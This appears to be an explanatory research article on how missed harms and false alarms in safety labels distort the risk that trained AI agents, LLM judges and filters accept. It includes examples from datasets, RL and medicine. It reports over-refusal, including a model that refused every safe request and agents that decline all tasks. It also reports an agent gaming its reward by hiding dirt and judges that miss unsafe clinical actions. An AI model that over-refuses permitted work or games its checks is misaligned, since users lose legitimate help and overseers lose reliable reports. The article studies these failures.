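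Kumar and colleagues' checker flagged only 6.6 percent of preferred HH-RLHF responses as unsafe, far below the audit's 43.7 percent. Much of the difference probably comes from the samples. The audit's figure covers only the harmless portion, which makes up about 27 percent of the dataset, so it amounts to about 12 percent of the whole. Kumar and colleagues also left out longer conversations, and their checker tended to miss harm.

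### What pushes raters towards over-reporting

Anthropic gave the crowdworkers no definition of harm because it wanted varied conversations. Chehbouni and colleagues found that some workers took harm to mean violent crime, while others tried to provoke the chatbot with questions about farts or alphabet soup. All of these conversations have equal weight in the dataset.

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) warned that raters without precise instructions may fall back on personal biases, and that a model trained on their ratings may become overcautious. In one experiment, some raters favoured responses about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

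One alternative to training on human safety rankings is to split the safety policy into simple statements, such as "the response contains a short apology". A language model estimated whether each statement was true of a response, and the results adjusted the reward during training. In a test with human evaluators, the model trained this way complied with 97.0 percent of safe requests, compared with 84.7 percent for a model trained on human safety rankings. However, 2.7 percent of its responses were unsafe, while the model trained on rankings gave no unsafe responses, so some of the second model's caution was useful.

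Vague instructions don't explain this gap well, because the raters had detailed guidelines and months of practice. The mix of examples may matter more. After a first training run on the human data, the model refused every safe request in the evaluation set. Mu and colleagues traced this to a shortage of examples in which raters had ranked refusals of safe requests low, and they had to fix the data before continuing. A model can learn to over-refuse in this way even when every label is correct, if the data contains too few such examples.

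The layout of a form can also change how much harm raters report. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) compared five versions of a form for labelling tweets. The version affected both the share of tweets that people marked as hateful or offensive and the predictions of models trained on their labels. One possible reason is that the button for hate speech came first in the list.

A long checklist can give raters more chances to mislabel a harmless conversation as unsafe. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes conversations between people and a chatbot. For 350 of these, raters answered 16 safety questions, on subjects ranging from violence to the endorsement of brands, and a single "yes" labeled the whole conversation unsafe. If a rater wrongly answered "yes" to each question one time in a hundred, independently of the others, about 15 percent of harmless conversations would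 be labeled unsafe.

There is much less evidence that fatigue or pay leads to over-reporting. *Annotation Sensitivity* raises the possibility of fatigue effects but did not test for them. In the sentence study by Chew and colleagues, errors varied somewhat between labelling sessions, but less than between raters. Fatigue could just as well cause under-reporting, since the quickest way through a checklist like the one in DICES is to answer "no" every time. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. If that label is "safe", the rater misses harms but raises no false alarms.

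### When disagreement is not error

One conversation in DICES shows why some researchers object to treating disagreement as error at all. A user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully answered that it would be there when the user returned. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report that 36 percent of the 25 White raters and 70 percent of the 23 Black raters called the conversation unsafe. They suggest that generations of racist violence against Black Americans explain the difference. They chose this conversation as an illustration, so the gap may not be typical. However, when they analyzed all 1,340 conversations, they also found systematic differences between demographic groups, often tied to combinations such as ethnicity and gender.

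The mechanical faults in the four-way split do not explain a gap like this one well, because the researchers had already removed the careless raters and everyone saw the same question. A majority vote would overrule one group's sincere view, and which group would depend on who was on the panel. Most labelling projects use only three to five raters per item. With the percentages above, a panel of five White raters would call the conversation unsafe about 25 percent of the time, and a panel of five Black raters more than 80 percent of the time. Aroyo and colleagues therefore treat such differences as diversity worth recording, rather than assuming they are a bias to remove.

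Keeping raters' differences in the data makes careless labels harder to remove, because a careless rater and a dissenting one can look alike. Aroyo and colleagues leave this problem open. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) addresses it with a statistical model that uses raters' backgrounds to discard noise while keeping systematic disagreement between groups. On synthetic data, the model recovered the true labels better than traditional ways of combining votes. But this kind of method depends on knowing which groups matter, and a sincere minority within a group could still be mistaken for noise.

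The main reply to the objection is that training has to pick a target anyway, because the chatbot will either give that answer about the lynching tree or it won't. Developers who train on every rater's vote separately, instead of settling the disagreement, have also picked a target. Their model learns to predict the share of raters who object, and the threshold sets how large that share must be to block an answer. In this case, 61 of the 104 raters (59 percent) objected. Following the overall majority or using a 5 percent threshold would block the answer, but following the majority of White raters would allow it.

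The choice of target can also reverse the direction of the error. Trust and safety experts labelled the same 350 conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34 percent of them. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" in 30 percent of the conversations, and the reverse happened in only 4 percent. These disagreements are mostly harms missed by the crowd if the experts' policy defines harm, but mostly false alarms by the experts if the crowd's view defines it. The rates *m* and *f* therefore have no definite values until the developers specify which definition they are using.

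For some harms, such as offence, developers could define the true risk, *p*, as the share of users whom a response would hurt. A dissenting vote is then one observation in a survey rather than an error, and developers need a mix of raters that matches their users. The 59 percent comes from a panel with about as many Black raters as White ones, so a chatbot with a different mix of users would need a different figure. This definition doesn't suit the file-deletion agent, because whether somebody still needed a file doesn't depend on raters' opinions.

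## Calculating how uniform errors shift the accepted risk

Designers can calculate how much risk a trained system will accept if they know roughly how often its labels miss harm (*m*) or falsely indicate it (*f*). The calculation is short if the errors are nondifferential and the system has enough data to learn the reported risk, *q*, accurately.

### A threshold on predicted risk

The formula for reported risk, *q* = (1 − *m*)*p* + *f*(1 − *p*), can be rearranged as

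*q* = *f* + *Jp*.

A perfectly safe action therefore has a reported risk of *f*, and each point of true risk adds *J* points to that. If the system acts whenever *q* is at most some limit *t*, then it acts whenever

*p* ≤ (*t* − *f*) / *J*.

The right-hand side is the system's risk tolerance. For the file-deletion agent, with *m* at 20 percent, *f* at 2 percent and a limit of 5 percent, the tolerance is 0.03 / 0.78, or 3.8 percent. The table gives the tolerance for this and three other pairs of error rates.

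| Error rates | Tolerance at a 1% limit | At a 5% limit | At a 10% limit | Limit at which the errors cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 40%, *f* = 0 | 1.7% | 8.3% | 16.7% | None |
| *m* = 0, *f* = 4% | Declines everything | 1.0% | 6.3% | None |
| *m* = 40%, *f* = 2% | Declines everything | 5.2% | 13.8% | 4.8% |
| *m* = 20%, *f* = 2% | Declines everything | 3.8% | 10.3% | 9.1% |

False alarms have a much larger effect than misses because harmless cases are more common. At a true risk of 5 percent, there are 19 harmless tasks for every harmful one, so one extra percentage point of *f* adds as many "harmful" labels as 19 extra points of *m* remove. A miss rate of 40 percent and a false-alarm rate of 2 percent therefore almost cancel at a limit of 5 percent. At a limit of 10 percent, there are only nine harmless tasks for every harmful one, so the misses outweigh the false alarms and the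 agent accepts a risk of 13.8 percent.

Among tasks with a true risk of *t*, misses remove the "harmful" label from a share *mt* of tasks, and false alarms add it to a share *f*(1 − *t*). The two shares are equal when *t* = *f* / (*f* + *m*). The system accepts more risk than its designers intended if their limit is above this break-even point, and less if it is below. Goldstein and colleagues give the same formula for the prevalence at which the recorded rate of a disease is correct, and point out that many of the individual diagnoses are still wrong. Similarly, an agent whose errors cancel has the right tolerance, but many tasks in its log are still mislabeled.

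If *m* and *f* are equal, the break-even point is one half, so the errors make a system with a low harm limit too cautious. Menon and colleagues prove that the limit applied to the noisy labels then has to move from *t* to *t* + *f*(1 − 2*t*). With both rates at 2 percent, designers who want a limit of 5 percent would have to set it at 6.8 percent. If they leave it at 5 percent, the agent will accept a true risk of at most 3.1 percent.

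When the limit is below *f*, even a perfectly safe task looks too dangerous, and the agent declines everything. This can easily happen with automated judges. The four judges that Eiras and colleagues tested all had false-alarm rates of at least 10 percent on the original responses, so an agent trained on labels with those rates would decline every task if the limit were 5 percent. Developers would notice this and would probably raise the limit until the agent became useful. But when the limit is just above *f*, the tolerance is very sensitive to it. With WildGuard's original rates (*m* = 2 percent, *f* = 12 percent), raising the limit from 15 to 20 percent raises the tolerance from 3.5 to 9.3 percent.

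The same arithmetic applies when developers test a finished model instead of training one. To certify that a language model's failure rate is below a limit α when an automated judge counts the failures, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert α into a limit of *f* + *J*α on the recorded failure rate. Developers who skip this step can pass a bad model or fail a good one. With the error rates that Hu measured for OLMo-2-7B (*m* = 54 percent, *f* = 10 percent), a model with a true failure rate of almost 42 percent would pass an uncorrected limit of 25 percent. With those of Llama-3.1-8B (*f* = 85 percent), even a model that never failed would not pass.

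### A limit on the share of harm that gets through

Some designers instead limit the share of truly harmful cases that a filter lets through, an approach statisticians call Neyman-Pearson classification. Under this limit, uniform errors can only make a two-class filter too strict.

In the running example, 59 tasks are labelled "harmful", but 19 of them are harmless. A perfect filter would let those 19 through. Judged by the labels, it would have let through 19 of 59 harmful tasks, or 32 percent, and failed a limit of 10 percent. To pass while still blocking every harmful task, it could let through only about 6 of the 19. The 19 are a random sample of the harmless tasks, so the filter would have to block about 69 percent of all harmless tasks. Missed harms alone would not cause this problem. They make the set of tasks labelled "harmful" smaller, but if every harm is equally likely to be missed,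 the remaining ones are still representative.

*Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that, with two classes, a filter trained without accounting for label noise makes far fewer of the restricted errors than its limit allows. Zhang, Tian and Li (2026) note in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* that this increases errors of the other kind. They add that with more than two classes, ignoring the noise leads to systematic violations of the limits.

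### A limit on total cost

In constrained reinforcement learning, the limit applies to a total. Suppose that an episode has *H* steps and that the cost of each step is its harm label. If *C* is the expected number of truly harmful steps, the expected recorded cost is *fH* + *JC*. A policy that keeps the recorded cost within a limit *d* therefore only guarantees that

*C* ≤ (*d* − *fH*) / *J*.

Researchers often test algorithms with a cost limit of 25 and episodes of up to 1,000 steps. *SGPC* and *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Simsir, Demiray and Oguz, 2026) both use these values and test on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. In the tasks Simsir and colleagues use, each step has a cost of either 0 or 1. The simulator records these costs without error, but the sensors on a real robot would not. The table shows how much true cost the limit would allow if the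 sensors missed 30 percent of harmful steps. It also includes the stricter limits of 15 and 5 that *SGPC* tests.

| False-alarm rate | Recorded cost of a harmless episode | True cost allowed, *d* = 25 | *d* = 15 | *d* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 35.7 | 21.4 | 7.1 |
| 1% | 10 | 21.7 | 7.2 | No policy complies |
| 2.5% | 25 | 0 | No policy complies | No policy complies |

A limit of 25 over 1,000 steps averages 2.5 percent per step, and the break-even formula applies to that average. If the sensor misses 30 percent of harms, a false-alarm rate of about 0.8 percent would offset the misses. A small increase in the false-alarm rate can therefore turn a limit that is too loose into one that is too strict, and a rate above 2.5 percent makes the limit impossible to meet.

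Many algorithms enforce a cost limit by adjusting the weight of a penalty, and an impossible limit drives that weight up. In the method of Simsir and colleagues, the weight rises whenever the recent recorded cost exceeds the limit, by an amount proportional to the relative excess, up to a cap of 10. If the false-alarm rate is 4 percent, a policy that does no harm has a recorded cost of 40, which is 60 percent over the limit. With the step size of 0.01 that Simsir and colleagues use for several tasks, the weight would reach its cap after about 1,700 updates and stay there, so the algorithm would keep penalising the policy as heavily as it can for harm it did not do.

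The opposite failure is harder to notice. Simsir and colleagues prove that the average recorded cost cannot stay above the limit for long while the weight is below its cap, but they state that this applies only to the cost figures the algorithm receives. If the sensors miss 30 percent of harms and never raise false alarms, training can settle at a recorded cost of exactly 25 while the true cost is nearly 36.

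The number of false alarms also depends on how many steps an episode lasts. In some tasks an episode can end early, for example when a walking robot falls over. If the monitor raises false alarms at a constant rate per step, a policy that ends its episodes after 500 steps gets half as many per episode as one that continues for 1,000, so label errors can reward a system for taking fewer steps.

### A fixed penalty for each recorded harm

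A simpler method subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for each recorded harm. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) does this with a simulated cleaning agent. The agent loses a constant amount for every step in which it covers dirt instead of removing it, and again if it ends the episode still carrying dirt.

Suppose that completing a task is worth *b* and that each recorded harm costs λ. With perfect labels, the expected penalty for a task is λ*p*, so acting pays if *p* is below *b*/λ. With imperfect labels, the expected penalty is

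λ*f* + λ*Jp*.

The weight on true harm has shrunk from λ to λ*J*, and the agent receives an extra penalty of λ*f* that does not depend on the risk. The effect of this penalty depends on how often declined tasks are flagged. If the monitor flags them at the same rate *f*, the penalty is the same whether the agent acts or declines, so it does not affect the choice. But often nobody would flag a declined task. For example, no one can blame the agent for a missing file if it deletes nothing. In such cases, the extra penalty applies only when the agent acts, which discourages it from acting.

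If λ is 20 for the file-deletion agent, a task worth 1 is worth doing up to a true risk of 5 percent. When *m* is 20 percent and *f* is 2 percent, the weight on true harm falls to 15.6 and each task carries a fixed penalty of 0.4. The table shows the highest risk at which the agent acts.

| Value of the task | Perfect labels | Declining never flagged | Declining flagged at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
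| 0.3 | 1.5% | Never acts | 1.9% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 3.8% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 15.0% | 16.7% | 19.2% |

The middle column shows that the same agent can be too cautious on some tasks and too reckless on others. It refuses all tasks worth less than 0.4, however safe, and accepts too much risk on tasks worth 3, so its average caution might look about right. The change from 3.8 to 6.4 percent for an ordinary task also shows that designers cannot tell whether the labels make the agent more or less cautious unless they know whether a false alarm can occur when it does nothing.

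*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) analyses a reward that has only two values and flips from one to the other at fixed rates. These errors shrink every difference in reward by the same factor, the counterpart of *J*. In episodes of fixed length, the best policy therefore stays the best, although the agent needs more data to find it. However, when only the harm penalty depends on the labels, the errors shrink the harm and leave the benefit unchanged, so the best policy can change.

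### A planner that stopped short of its goal

In one experiment, a noisy safety signal made an agent too cautious. Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints*, simulated an agent that has to reach a goal on a flat surface without entering a forbidden disk or leaving a square workspace. The agent samples many possible paths, discards those that seem to break a constraint, and uses the best of the rest to decide where to sample next. It judges a path by the distance to the edge of each forbidden area, which is positive where the agent is safe and negative where it is not.

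With exact distances, the agent came within 0.23 units of the goal and never broke a constraint. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues then added normally distributed noise with a spread of 0.35 to the distances. The agent no longer reached the goal, getting no closer than 3.94 units, and it stayed at least 1.00 unit away from the disk, compared with 0.67 before. They call the agent over-cautious and attribute this to unsafe regions that did not exist. These figures come from only five runs, but the difference is large.

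The noise in this experiment is continuous rather than a flipped label, so it has no single *m* and *f*, and the formulas above do not predict the 3.94. The agent also planned with the noisy signal rather than learning from it. Still, the mechanism resembles the tax on acting. The noise was equally likely to make a place look safer or more dangerous than it was, but the agent could always stay where it was, and one bad reading could make a whole path look unsafe. If each of the eight steps in a plan has its own error, the lowest of the eight errors is about −0.5 on average, so safe paths near the disk will often seem to cross it.

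However, noise does not always lead to caution. In another version of the experiment, the distances were exact but the agent's internal model had an 80 percent error in speed. This agent reached the goal and broke constraints in three of the five runs.

### Rankings survive, but ratios may not

Uniform errors don't change the ranking of actions as long as *J* is positive, because a higher true risk then always means a higher reported risk. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper from gamma-ray astronomy, concludes that a classifier can learn the best scoring function directly from the noisy labels, so the only difficulty is finding the decision threshold. Menon and colleagues prove that the ranking can also stay the same under some errors that vary from case to case, mainly those that are most frequent where the true outcome is most uncertain.

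Uniform errors shrink the gaps between actions' reported risks. If two actions differ in true risk by 2 points and *J* is 0.78, their reported risks differ by only 1.56 points. A small log is then more likely to put them in the wrong order by chance.

If labels miss some harms but never raise false alarms, the ratio between two risks stays correct, because every reported risk is the true risk times 1 − *m* and this factor cancels. False alarms add roughly the same amount to both risks, which pulls the ratio towards 1. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Cappelleri and Chambers, 2021) gives the example of a treatment that works for 80 percent of patients, compared with 40 percent in a control group. The true ratio is 2, and it stays at 2 if the records miss the same share of successes in both groups. With no missed successes and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent,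 it falls only to 1.88.

That small change could make false alarms seem unimportant, but the outcome in this example is very common. Ii, Hiro and Nakazuru (2022), in *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias*, derive a formula that shows how the distortion depends on the baseline risk. In the notation used here, a true ratio *R* turns into

*R* + (1 − *R*) / (1 + *p*₀(*L* − 1)),

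where *p*₀ is the true risk of the action used as the baseline and *L* is (1 − *m*)/*f*, the number of times more often the labels flag a harmful case than a harmless one. When *p*₀ is small, the denominator is close to 1 and almost nothing remains of the difference. The table applies this to three pairs of actions, one of which is always twice as risky as the other.

| True risks | Reported ratio, 40% misses only | Reported ratio, 5% false alarms only |
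|---|---|---|
| 80% and 40% | 2.00 | 1.88 |
| 10% and 5% | 2.00 | 1.49 |
| 2% and 1% | 2.00 | 1.16 |

A simulation of vaccine studies shows the same contrast with a much lower false-alarm rate. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* (Eusebi, Speybroeck and colleagues, 2023) simulates studies of 10,000 people in which 20 percent of the unvaccinated have the disease. It measures the vaccine's effect with an odds ratio, which compares the odds of disease (the chance of having it divided by the chance of not having it) in vaccinated and unvaccinated people. In the scenarios with nondifferential errors, the test misses the same share of infections in both groups, either 2.5 or 7.5 percent.

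When the test raised no false alarms, the median estimate was only 1 to 3 percent too high. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the vaccine always looked noticeably less effective than it was. Under the formula for reported risk, a true odds ratio of 0.10 would appear as about 0.14. Only about 2.4 percent of the vaccinated people in that scenario were infected, so false alarms in 1 percent of the healthy ones add substantially to their recorded cases. False alarms add very little to the recorded cases among the unvaccinated.

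A ratio of risks is unbiased under nondifferential errors only if there are no false alarms, as the example from Cappelleri and Chambers shows. Eusebi and colleagues state the result without this condition. Odds ratios are less robust, because misses also distort them when the outcome is common. In the same example, missing 40 percent of successes would lower the odds ratio from its true value of 6 to 2.9.

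The distortion matters most to AI developers when they set a relative target. Suppose they will release a new version of the file-deletion agent only if it causes at most half as much harm as the old one, and the new version cuts true harm from 2 percent of tasks to 1 percent. If *m* is 20 percent and *f* is 2 percent, recorded harm falls by only 22 percent, from 3.6 to 2.8 percent of tasks, so the developers reject a version that meets their target.

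## Recognising errors that depend on the action or the case

The calculations so far gave every action the same miss rate and false-alarm rate. In practice these rates often differ. For example, operators of driverless cars report crashes under different rules than human drivers do. Such differences can lead a system to prefer the more dangerous of two actions. They also mean that a single written limit allows very different amounts of risk in different cases.

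### When the ranking of two actions reverses

Suppose the file-deletion agent can free up space in two ways. Action A, deleting old project files, does harm in 4 percent of tasks, and people report all of these harms. Action B, deleting archived files, does harm in 6 percent of tasks, but people report only half of them. Nobody reports harm that didn't happen. The log therefore shows harm in 4 percent of A's tasks and 3 percent of B's, so an agent that learns from it picks B. Over 1,000 tasks, B does harm 60 times, while A would do harm 40 times.

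To find out when this happens, give each action its own error rates. If B is truly the more dangerous action, the labels reverse the ranking when

*f*_A + *J*_A *p*_A > *f*_B + *J*_B *p*_B.

Without false alarms, this simplifies to

*p*_B / *p*_A < (1 − *m*_A) / (1 − *m*_B).

The right-hand side is the share of A's harms that people report divided by the share of B's harms that they report. In the example it is 2, so B looks safer than A as long as B's true risk is below 8 percent.

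When harm is rare, false alarms can reverse a ranking more easily than misses. Misses alone can make A look worse than B only if the labels miss more than a third of B's harms. A false-alarm rate of 2.1 percent on A is enough if the labels miss no harms and B has no false alarms.

Menon and colleagues point out that a case's error rates need not be related to its true risk, so the ranking may not be preserved. Their proof that it can be preserved when errors are concentrated on uncertain cases also assumes that the miss rate minus the false-alarm rate does not rise with risk. In the example, that difference rises from 0 for A to 0.5 for B. Designers should therefore worry most when the more dangerous actions are also harder to monitor.

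### One written limit becomes several

A system's risk tolerance is still (*t* − *f*) / *J*, but each kind of case has its own *f* and *J*. The table shows how much risk the system accepts in four kinds of case when its designers specify a limit of 5 percent, and how that changes if they lower the limit to 2 percent.

| Error rates for this kind of case | Tolerance at a 5% limit | At a 2% limit |
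|---|---|---|
| *m* = 10%, *f* = 0 | 5.6% | 2.2% |
| *m* = 60%, *f* = 0 | 12.5% | 5.0% |
| *m* = 10%, *f* = 3% | 2.3% | Declines everything |
| *m* = 60%, *f* = 3% | 5.4% | Declines everything |

No single limit works for all four. Lowering it to 2 percent gives the right tolerance where the labels miss 60 percent of harms and contain no false alarms, but makes the agent much too cautious elsewhere. Even when misses and false alarms are equally likely on any given case, the adjusted limit that Menon and colleagues derive depends on that case's error rate. An intended limit of 5 percent becomes 6.8 percent at an error rate of 2 percent, and 14 percent at an error rate of 10 percent. Training methods that correct the loss case by case also require the error rates for each case.

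In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) describe the same effect in algorithmic fairness, where one threshold on a biased label becomes a different implicit threshold for each group of people. They warn that testing the model against the same label can hide the problem, because the model may predict that label well for every group.

### The better-observed group looks worse

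The vaccine simulation by Eusebi and colleagues also includes scenarios with differential errors, in which the test catches 97.5 percent of infections in one group and 92.5 percent in the other. When there are no false positives, the median odds ratio is 9 percent too high if the test catches a larger share of infections among the vaccinated, and 4 percent too low if it catches a larger share among the unvaccinated. The vaccine looks less effective than it is in the first case and more effective than it is in the second.

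These biases are modest, but they come from a gap of only five percentage points in the share of infections caught. Adding a false-alarm rate of 1 percent makes the odds ratio too high in every scenario, by 8 to 38 percent. Missing more infections among the vaccinated makes the vaccine look more effective than it is, but the false alarms outweigh that effect.

The same error can make an effective AI safeguard look harmful. Suppose developers add a confirmation step before each deletion, and the step also reminds users to report lost files. If the increase in reporting outweighs the reduction in harm, recorded harm will rise, and the developers may remove the step even though it works.

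### A cost label that understated illness

The best-documented case of such a label in real use comes from US health care. Hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that offer extra nursing attention and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one widely used algorithm with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm, which did not use race as an input, predicted each patient's medical costs as a stand-in for medical need.

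Sicker people cost more to treat, but so do people who can get care more easily. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons including barriers that poorer patients face, discrimination and lower trust in the health system. Cost understated Black patients' needs much as a higher miss rate would have, although it is an amount rather than a yes-or-no label and so has no *m* or *f*.

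At the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. In effect, Black patients had to have more untreated need than White patients before they were offered help. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed. In the simulation, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

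Checking the scores against costs would have revealed little wrong. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. The count of illnesses is also an imperfect measure, because it relies on diagnoses and Black patients had fewer outpatient visits at which a doctor could make one. If fewer visits led to more missed diagnoses, the true gap in illness was larger than the measured one.

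Human review corrected little of this. Doctors considered patients with scores above the 55th percentile, and 19.2 percent of the patients enrolled in the programme were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, while choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9 percent.

Changing the label worked much better. The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758, without changing the inputs or the training process.

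### Why more data and more raters do not help

When misreported labels reverse the ranking of two actions, a longer log makes the reversal more likely to appear and the agent more confident in the wrong choice. With 100 tasks each of actions A and B, B wrongly appears less harmful about 57 percent of the time. This rises to about 88 percent with 1,000 tasks each, and with 10,000 it happens almost always.

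Giving the model more inputs can also make its estimates less accurate. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that an input is best left out if, once the remaining inputs are taken into account, it is correlated with the label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. Folder type is such an input in the file-deletion example, because archives have more harm but fewer reports of it. A model given the folder type estimates a risk of 3 percent for archives and 4 percent for other folders, when the true risks are 6 and 4 percent. If both kinds of task are equally common, a model without the folder type estimates 3.5 percent for each. Its average squared error is 3.25, compared with 4.5 for the model given the folder type.

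Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found the same pattern in a synthetic version of the health data. They trained two models to predict costs, one using only current health and one also using past costs and demographic details. At every programme size they examined, the model with fewer inputs found more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. Leaving out an input does not correct the label, though. Both estimates for the archive are still far too low, and leaving out an input that is strongly related to true harm makes predictions worse.

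Adding raters of the same kind can widen the gap in error rates between cases. Suppose raters independently miss 10 percent of obvious harms and 60 percent of subtle ones. A majority vote of five then misses about 1 percent of the obvious harms but 68 percent of the subtle ones. If reported harm is limited to 5 percent and there are no false alarms, the vote lowers the true rate of obvious harm allowed from 5.6 to 5.0 percent, but raises the true rate of subtle harm allowed from 12.5 to 15.8 percent. Raters from different backgrounds may help, but only if the vote does not overrule the ones who notice the harm.

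Designers also cannot rely on fairness constraints that use the same labels. *Understanding Algorithmic Discrimination in Health Economics Through the Lens of Measurement Errors* (Basu, Hammarlund and colleagues, 2021) shows that forcing a model to have equal error rates across groups may increase discrimination when the outcome is mismeasured.

### Comparing audited error rates

The most direct test for differential error is to draw an audit sample from each action, group and level of severity, and compare their miss and false-alarm rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how comparisons can mislead without this step. Automated judges marked exam answers from two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, as right or wrong. In biology, Gemma's true score was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's, but one judge's marks put it 12.7 points lower. That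 judge had a Youden index of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Correcting both scores with a single set of error rates widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points.

Fiedler recommends comparing *J* across models before sharing a correction between them, but warns that similar values are not enough. In mathematics, the two models' true scores were almost equal and the difference in *J* was small enough to be due to chance, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. *J* alone can mislead partly because it doesn't reflect the balance between misses and false alarms. For example, labels with *m* = 20 percent and *f* = 2 percent have the same *J* as labels with the two rates swapped.

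Small samples are a more common problem. An audit needs about 80 true harms for each action to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a miss rate of 20 percent from one of 40 percent. At a true risk of 5 percent, that means re-examining about 1,600 tasks for each action. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) illustrates the problem in its audit of a judge that checks whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the audit had only three labels for items that did not exist, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

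The audit can also share the errors it is meant to find. In the same study, the labelling form showed people the judge's verdict, which may have biased their answers towards it. An audit of the file-deletion agent would have a similar problem if it only asked users whether they had lost anything, because they have not yet looked for many of the archived files. A comparison by folder can show equal rates even if the errors depend on something else, such as the type of file.

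### Sending the same case through different channels

Designers can also have several sensors, judges or groups of raters assess the same cases, so that differences in their verdicts cannot come from differences in the cases. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle human rights, the judges Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses, while ChatGPT did the opposite. Fanar's safety filter also blocked verdicts on many of the violations. A script that skips cases without a verdict would leave such violations out of the training data, so designers should count missing verdicts as well as wrong ones.

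When channels disagree, planting a known harm shows which one is right. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Neda Ghafouri (2026) took correct runs by AI agents working with electronic health records and made 416 copies, each with one clinical error, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped laboratory check. Six judges assessed the originals and the copies. For each kind of error, the Youden index is the share of faulty copies flagged minus the share of originals flagged.

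Ghafouri also varied how much of each run the judges could read. The table gives the average results when the judges had instructions to check each step.

| What the judges could read | *J* for errors that leave the final answer unchanged | False alarms on correct runs |
|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 39% |
| Also the responses from the health records | 0.81 | 7% |

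A judge, however capable, cannot detect a skipped laboratory check if it reads only the final answer, and neither can a panel of such judges. Training an agent on their labels would teach it to treat skipping checks as safe.

Planted errors cover only the kinds of harm that somebody thought of. Severe ones may also be scarce, and only 12 of Ghafouri's 416 errors were in the most severe category. Running a case through several judges doesn't reveal harms that never reach any of them. For the file-deletion agent, designers could temporarily hide a few needed files in both kinds of folder, keep copies, and count how many files from each kind are reported missing.

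### Checking recorded harm against independent outcomes

If an agent switches from action A to action B, recorded harm falls from 40 to 30 per 1,000 tasks while true harm rises from 40 to 60. Someone who saw only the log would think the switch had reduced harm. A measure that does not depend on the same reports, such as the file server's count of failed attempts to open deleted files, could reveal the increase.

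Obermeyer and colleagues used laboratory results and vital signs in this way. Among patients with the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes and higher blood pressure, which confirmed that the gap was not just due to how doctors counted illnesses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) gives a starker example from AI agents that handle transactions. An automated judge reported no defects in a batch of conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23.

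The independent measure must be related to true harm in the same way for every group or action. Mhasawade and colleagues show that if such a measure also follows from the true outcome, a difference in the measure between groups with the same risk score is evidence of a real difference in the true outcome. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because a noisy measure can hide a real gap. The measure must also cover enough time for harm to appear. Failed attempts to open archived files may take a year to appear, and until then both the log and the server's count would make action B look safe.

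## Following the errors as the system learns from its own behaviour

A classifier usually learns from a fixed log, but a system that learns by trial and error adds to its log as it goes. Its policy determines which cases arise, and the labels on those cases then change the policy. Because some kinds of case are easier to mislabel than others, the miss rate, *m*, and the false-alarm rate, *f*, can shift during training even if every sensor, judge and rater works exactly as before.

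The share of harms that go unreported, *m*, can grow as the file-deletion agent learns from its own behaviour. Deleting project files (action A) does harm in 4 percent of tasks and deleting archived files (action B) does harm in 6 percent, but B looks safer because people report all of A's harms and only half of B's. If the agent uses both actions equally often, 1,000 tasks cause 50 harms and people report 35 of them, so *m* is 30 percent. Once training on the log has led the agent to use B for nine tasks in ten, 1,000 tasks cause 58 harms and people report 31, so *m* is 47 percent. The next round of training will favour B even more.

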